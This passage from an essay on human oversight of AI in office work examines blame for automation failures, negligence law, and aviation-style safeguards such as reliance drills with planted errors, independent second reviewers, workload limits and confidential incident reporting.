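One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, and the indirect reading was wrong, so the operators thought there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but kept the plant running. Early newspaper reports blamed human error. A presidential commission found deeper problems with how the plant operated, but it too wrote that the accident would have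 been minor "except for human failures".

Elish argues that the operators took most of the blame for a situation that designers, managers and regulators had helped to create, though she doesn't claim that the operators did everything right. In an office too, the person checking AI drafts often hasn't chosen the tool or the pace of work.

One reply is that the person who signs can refuse to sign. The partner at the tax firm faced no emergency and was not relying on a misleading gauge, and could have asked where the deadline came from or sent the letter back. A signature is worth something to the client because the partner can withhold it, and a partner who signs without asking has chosen to take the risk.

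That is a good answer for the partner but a poor one for a junior adviser, who may lose the job by refusing. It is also weaker if the firm expects partners to sign 100 letters a day and complains when they fall behind. And people refuse only when they suspect a problem, but a fluent letter with a plausible date gives them little reason to suspect one. A fair test might be to ask whether anyone at the firm has ever held up a letter for checking, and what happened to them afterwards.

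Vicarious liability partly answers Elish's concern because it usually makes the firm pay instead of the worker, but the worker can still lose their job or reputation.

### Should courts ask whether oversight was feasible?

Htin wants negligence law to take more account of what the person overseeing an AI system could realistically do. Htin starts from the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge. Under it, someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*.

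Suppose looking up a deadline costs £50 of the tax adviser's time, and the AI gets 1% of deadlines wrong. With £200,000 at stake, the expected loss without a check is £2,000. Even if the adviser would catch only half the errors, checking would save £1,000 on average, 20 times its cost, so skipping the check was clearly careless.

Htin's harder case is an AI system that finds tumours from patterns in scans that no doctor can see. A doctor can't verify such a finding however long they look at the scan, so *B* is effectively infinite. The formula might then leave no one liable for a patient's injury. Or a court might reason backwards from the injury and blame the doctor for missing something they couldn't have seen.

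To avoid both results, Htin would place duties on the organisations involved. The deployer would have to design a job that a person can actually do. It might ask people to record their own view before they see the AI's, and train them on examples of the system failing. If the AI caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. The deployer and the developer would both have to monitor the system and report failures.

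This would direct attention to whoever set the adviser's pace, which is better than blaming the last person to touch the letter. It also fits the evidence that people struggle to stay alert while watching a mostly reliable system. But a developer could follow a risk standard on paper and still sell a bad product. Htin may also go too far in calling some oversight impossible. Although no doctor can see the pattern in the scan, the hospital can compare the AI's findings with later biopsies and stop using the AI if too many are wrong.

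Htin also argues that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and that this is often the developer. For one tax letter, the cheapest person to prevent it is surely the adviser, who needs only £50 of working time to do so, but it is probably the provider if the same wrong deadline appears in letters from hundreds of firms.

A liability test based on feasibility would not help a client if everyone had done what was feasible and the error still got through. She would need her own insurance or a rule that makes someone pay even when no one is at fault, as the EU's does for injuries.

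## Which parts of aviation's system could work in offices?

Offices could copy aviation's tests, independent checks and confidential reporting more easily than its licences. The table compares typical American controls on an airline pilot with those on four people who might use AI in office work.

| | Airline pilot | Litigator | Auditor | Recruiter | Unlicensed analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
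| Licence | Yes, plus a rating for the aircraft type | Yes | Yes, for those who sign | No | No |
| Recurrent testing | At least yearly | No, only courses | No, only courses | No | No |
| Second checker | Another pilot, throughout the flight | Often a colleague, then the opponent | For listed companies, a reviewer outside the team | If the employer wants one | If the employer wants one |
| Workload limits | Legal caps on hours | None on review work | None on review work | None on review work | None on review work |
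| Incident reporting | Confidential, with limited immunity | Corrections to the court, often public | Mostly inside the firm | None required | None required |
| Outside investigation | An independent agency, after accidents | Courts and disciplinary bodies | A regulator, routinely | Agencies, mostly after complaints | Usually nobody |

### Licensing the people who use AI

*The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would require anyone using a system that the EU classes as high-risk to pass a course and exam lasting five to twelve hours in total. An international body would set the syllabus, and companies offering such systems would have to check that their users held a licence. An opinion article in TIME recommends the American military's approach, in which service members may have to pass courses and oral exams before driving a ship or firing a weapon. Al Hamadi, in *Do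 we need a "License" to use AI chatbots like ChatGPT?*, raises the idea of licensing ordinary chatbot users. Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, describes a law journal article about licensing the people who build AI.

At $50 an hour, the LessWrong course would cost an employer $250 to $600 per person in working time. A bank could afford that, but a charity with many occasional users might not. The TIME article admits that licences could create barriers to entry, add bureaucracy and leave companies with conflicting rules in different places. One reader of the LessWrong proposal objected that committees and pressure groups would write arbitrary requirements, and that the licence would mostly limit competition.

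A bigger problem is that a licence may not prevent the mistakes it is meant to prevent. TIME's example of a well-meaning user who needs training is a lawyer preparing a brief with ChatGPT, but lawyers already need a licence to practise, and courts have punished some who knew the risk well. A longer, 20-hour course also did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan from bad advice.

A pilot qualifies on the Boeing 737 and may then fly it for years. An analyst may use one AI assistant to translate a letter, forecast sales and summarise a lease in one morning, and the provider may replace the model behind it the following week. The LessWrong proposal favours a licence that never expires, though it accepts that rapid progress might justify a time limit. GPT-4o, which it includes in the current AI landscape, is now long out of date. An exam about the tool would also probably test the wrong thing,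 since in the Dissanayake experiment frequent use of AI agents didn't help people catch more defects.

It would make more sense to add a test of catching AI errors to the licences that professionals already need. Britain's Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of health and care workers, held a workshop in February 2026 on how those regulators should respond to AI use (Smith, Ives and colleagues, 2026, *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals*). A licence test wouldn't reach unlicensed analysts. For them, the most useful part of the military model is the separation of skill from authority. A naval officer who is qualified to release weapons must still ask the captain before launching certain types. Many firms already separate the two for payments, and could do the same for work that analysts do with AI agents.

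### Working without AI and catching planted errors

In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, eye specialists and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department call for doctors to do a minimum amount of work without AI, so that hospitals can tell whether the doctors' skills are fading (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026). They also suggest unannounced "surprise breaks", when staff have to manage without the AI. They remark that there is far more interest in testing AI systems than in testing doctors. Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease is one of the few exceptions, because it regularly measures how accurately its staff grade images.

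Practice without AI needn't reduce output much. Suppose AI makes an analyst 25% more productive and she works without it one day in 20. Over 20 days, she completes work that would take 24.75 days without AI. If she used AI every day, she would complete 25 days' worth, so the firm loses 1% of her output.

The benefit is harder to estimate because studies of skill loss conflict. Brookings' *Repaying the inheritance* argues that today's productivity gains come from people who learned to recognise a confident wrong answer before AI tools existed. It says they learned this by working through hard problems alone and having others correct them. If that is right, junior staff need unaided work more than senior staff do.

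A skilled reviewer can still fail to look closely at the AI's work. An office can test for this by planting errors. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, compare the method to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. In their example, an AI drafts doctors' replies to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a deliberate medical mistake. If a doctor tries to send one of these, the system blocks the email and the doctor learns what they missed. A first failure leads to a warning, and repeated failures might lead to a course. If many people fail, the organisation should consider redesigning the work or even withdrawing the AI.

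Airport security has long used a similar method. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices them.

An office can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors in the drafts they check. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors in a month and also find 12 real ones. If both kinds are equally hard to spot, the drafts contained about 20 real errors, and reviewers missed about eight of them.

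The method is much less informative about one person. A doctor who sends 50 emails a day would see about one planted error a month. If the doctor caught 6 out of 12 in a year, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 79%. For a team that caught 50 out of 100, the range would be about 40% to 60%. Employers should therefore use the results to judge a team or a tool, and be very cautious about using them to judge an individual.

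Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. People also find omissions hard to see, so a test made up of wrong dates and misspelt names could falsely reassure a firm.

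Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that drills could make staff anxious, teach them to reject good advice, or drive them to AI tools that the employer doesn't monitor. They would never run one in live nuclear command, where a mistake could be catastrophic. They outline a randomised trial with about 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce over-reliance, but report no results. There is a good case for using planted errors to measure how well people review, but it is not yet clear that they make people better reviewers.

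### When a second checker helps

The two pilots in a cockpit have different jobs, and one of them must monitor. Two reviewers in an office may each assume that the other is doing the careful reading, as in the Chicago lead-paint case. The invented figures below illustrate how much this matters.

| Arrangement | First reviewer catches | Second catches, of what is left | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
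| One careful reviewer | 60% | No second reviewer | 60% |
| Two careful reviewers | 60% | 60% | 84% |
| The second trusts the first | 60% | 20% | 68% |
| Each relies on the other | 30% | 30% | 51% |

Two people who rely on each other can therefore do worse than one person working alone. Even two careful reviewers will fall short of 84% if they have the same training and tend to miss the same things.

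One way to keep judgments independent is to make each one without seeing the others. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides, also without AI advice. The researchers simulated this by combining answers from ten existing datasets, in which 1,229 people had judged items such as skin lesions, hotel reviews and news headlines.

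This arrangement was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who simply received the AI's advice. People who initially disagreed with correct AI advice accepted it only 34% of the time, whereas the independent second person sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement did about 12 points worse than giving people advice. It did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. With a weak second person, people did worse than if they had just taken the AI's advice.

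A recruiter with 300 applications could try this, but would have to judge them all without seeing the AI's scores. The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases on average, so a colleague might have to review about 100 of them. The arrangement would be even harder to use for a consultant's report, which contains hundreds of claims rather than one yes-or-no question.

The second checker could also be an AI. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Communications of the ACM), Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz suggest that it may sometimes make more sense for AI to monitor people, as a spell-checker does, than for people to monitor AI. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93 because they missed different things. A firm would therefore gain more from a checker with different weaknesses than from running the same model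 twice. Litvak didn't count false alarms, though, which someone would have to sort through.

### Deciding before the AI answers

People who see an AI's answer first may never form an opinion of their own. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to prevent this on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others had to click a button to see it.

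When the AI was wrong, participants with one of these designs picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately and 49% for people without any AI. The designs therefore reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. They made no real difference to accuracy across all the questions, presumably because people also rejected more good suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues analysed the three designs together and found no significant differences between them, so the experiment can't show that deciding first is better than waiting.

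The evidence that users dislike such designs is weaker than later papers often suggest. On a five-point scale, participants rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with these designs and 3.78 when they saw the suggestion immediately, a difference that could be due to chance. They did find the designs more complex. People who liked and trusted a system more also tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, so an employer shouldn't choose a design by asking staff which one they like.

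An experiment closer to office work supports this. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some had to identify the plan's assumptions, and others had to consider what would happen if one of its steps changed. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most without adding mental effort, but users found the other question more helpful. Asking both seemed no better and possibly worse.

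These methods don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgments about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer would be easy to try in recruitment, where the software can hide its score until the recruiter has entered their own. It is less natural when someone asks AI for a first draft because they don't know what to write. An analyst could still take a minute to write down the rough figure they expect, which would at least make a surprising answer easier to notice.

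### Breaks, rotation and limits on volume

The law limits pilots' hours, but an office reviewer may be overloaded well before the end of a normal day. Sellen and Horvitz cite a classic study in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Mitchell and colleagues propose compulsory breaks, shifts for long-running tasks, and rotation between work with and without AI. They also suggest that an employer could give reviewers a break or a different task after they miss a planted error. They haven't tested these proposals on people who supervise agents.

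A limit on the number of drafts may matter more than a limit on hours. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer checked short drafts, some with one wrong figure. It caught 32% of the errors when it could look up only one figure per draft, 48% with three lookups, and all of them with nine. The test did not measure human reviewers, but it helps show how a limit on drafts would work.

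In the test, each lookup counted as three minutes, so a full check would take 27 minutes and a person could do about 13 in six hours. If a manager sends the reviewer 40 drafts, there is time for only three lookups per draft. At the AI reviewer's rate, the person would then catch 48% of the errors. If the firm instead has the reviewer check 13 drafts fully and sends out the other 27 unread, it would catch only about a third of the errors. A limit on drafts per reviewer protects clients only if the remaining drafts wait or go to another reviewer, which costs money.

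In the same test, an error that gets through counted as ten hours of work. On that basis, checking every line saves time overall once more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error (27 minutes divided by 600). With a more reliable AI, the firm might do better to check only the riskiest figures.

### Reporting mistakes in confidence

Pilots can often avoid a fine by reporting an inadvertent violation, but a lawyer's honest mistake may end up in a published ruling. Josef Huemer, who co-wrote the paper with Lufthansa, told Eye News that medicine has already adopted flight safety's culture, in which staff feel safe reporting errors. MIT AeroAstro describes a proposal to use the same approach to encourage reports of unsafe AI tools in health care.

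Unlike aviation's system, the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, relies largely on news reports that people submit. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. Both collections, and Damien Charlotin's list of court decisions, would miss a court case that AI invented and a paralegal deleted before filing, or a wrong tax deadline that the client hasn't discovered. None of the three can show how often AI makes mistakes.

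Errors that someone caught in time may be the most useful ones to share. If an auditor notices that a popular tool leaves footnotes out of its summaries, every other firm using it would want to know. Structural engineers in Britain have had a confidential reporting scheme, now called CROSS, since 2005, so this kind of reporting can work outside aviation.

A scheme for lawyers might waive a fine for anyone who reported an honest mistake before an opponent raised it. The lawyer would still have to correct the filing and tell the client, who could still claim compensation. The reports should go to an organisation that has no power to discipline anyone, as aviation's reports go to NASA. Legislators might also have to bar the use of the reports in lawsuits, because insurers could otherwise tell firms not to report mistakes.

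Immunity from a regulator's penalties would not reassure an unlicensed analyst, who is more likely to worry about a manager. The employer would have to promise not to punish honest reports, and staff would probably believe this only after seeing a colleague report a mistake and keep their job. The TIME article recommends that governments and professional bodies start building a system of qualifications by collecting reports of AI incidents. That order seems right, because writing a good test requires knowing which errors people miss.

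### Is an office enough like a cockpit?

Sellen and Horvitz take four warnings from aviation: people are poor at monitoring, struggle to take over suddenly, lose skills they don't use and trust machines too readily. They want AI to act as a co-pilot under a person who makes the critical decisions, though they would allow lighter oversight when the stakes are low and people understand the system well. They concede that human control doesn't always produce the most accurate result. The term "co-pilot" is a little misleading for much office work, where the AI does the task and the person monitors it.

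Ong and colleagues also prefer the idea of a digital copilot to that of an autopilot. They recommend the rule that pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing should reduce it step by step until they do. An analyst who has lost track of an agent could stop it and then approve its actions one at a time. But they don't offer aviation as a blueprint. Pilots may not use an automatic landing system above a set crosswind. Language models come with no comparable limits, and it is unclear whether engineers can build them in.

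One objection is that most office errors are reversible, so giving every memo two reviewers and a simulator exercise would be excessive. This is a good reason to choose controls by task rather than by profession. The same analyst might need no reviewer for meeting notes but two for a payment that the bank can't recall.

Another objection is that people often disagree about the right answer. "A diagnosis is not a runway," KevinMD's *AI in medicine vs aviation* (2026) says, and doctors and patients may not even agree on what they are trying to achieve. An employer can plant a false citation or a wrong total because everyone will accept that it is wrong, but it can't easily plant a bad judgment about which of two decent candidates to hire. For such decisions, comparing several people's independent opinions would be more informative than a detection rate. But many of the errors that have embarrassed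 law firms and consultancies were factual, and planted errors can imitate those.

The objection about surveillance is harder to answer. Mitchell and colleagues concede that recording how long reviewers take, how often they disagree with the AI and which planted errors they miss is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Also, if bonuses depended on catching planted errors, reviewers might flag everything doubtful and spoil good work.

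The EU's AI Act bans most uses of AI to infer workers' emotions, but BDA (2026), the German employers' federation, notes that the ban doesn't cover systems that detect tiredness in pilots and professional drivers to prevent accidents. An employer might argue that the same reasoning applies to tired auditors, but watching an auditor's face all day seems disproportionate when the firm could give the auditor less to read. Reporting the results of planted-error tests only for teams would remove much of the temptation to misuse them. Pilots already have some protection against punishment based on their flight data, and office staff could reasonably ask for a similar written promise before the tests begin.
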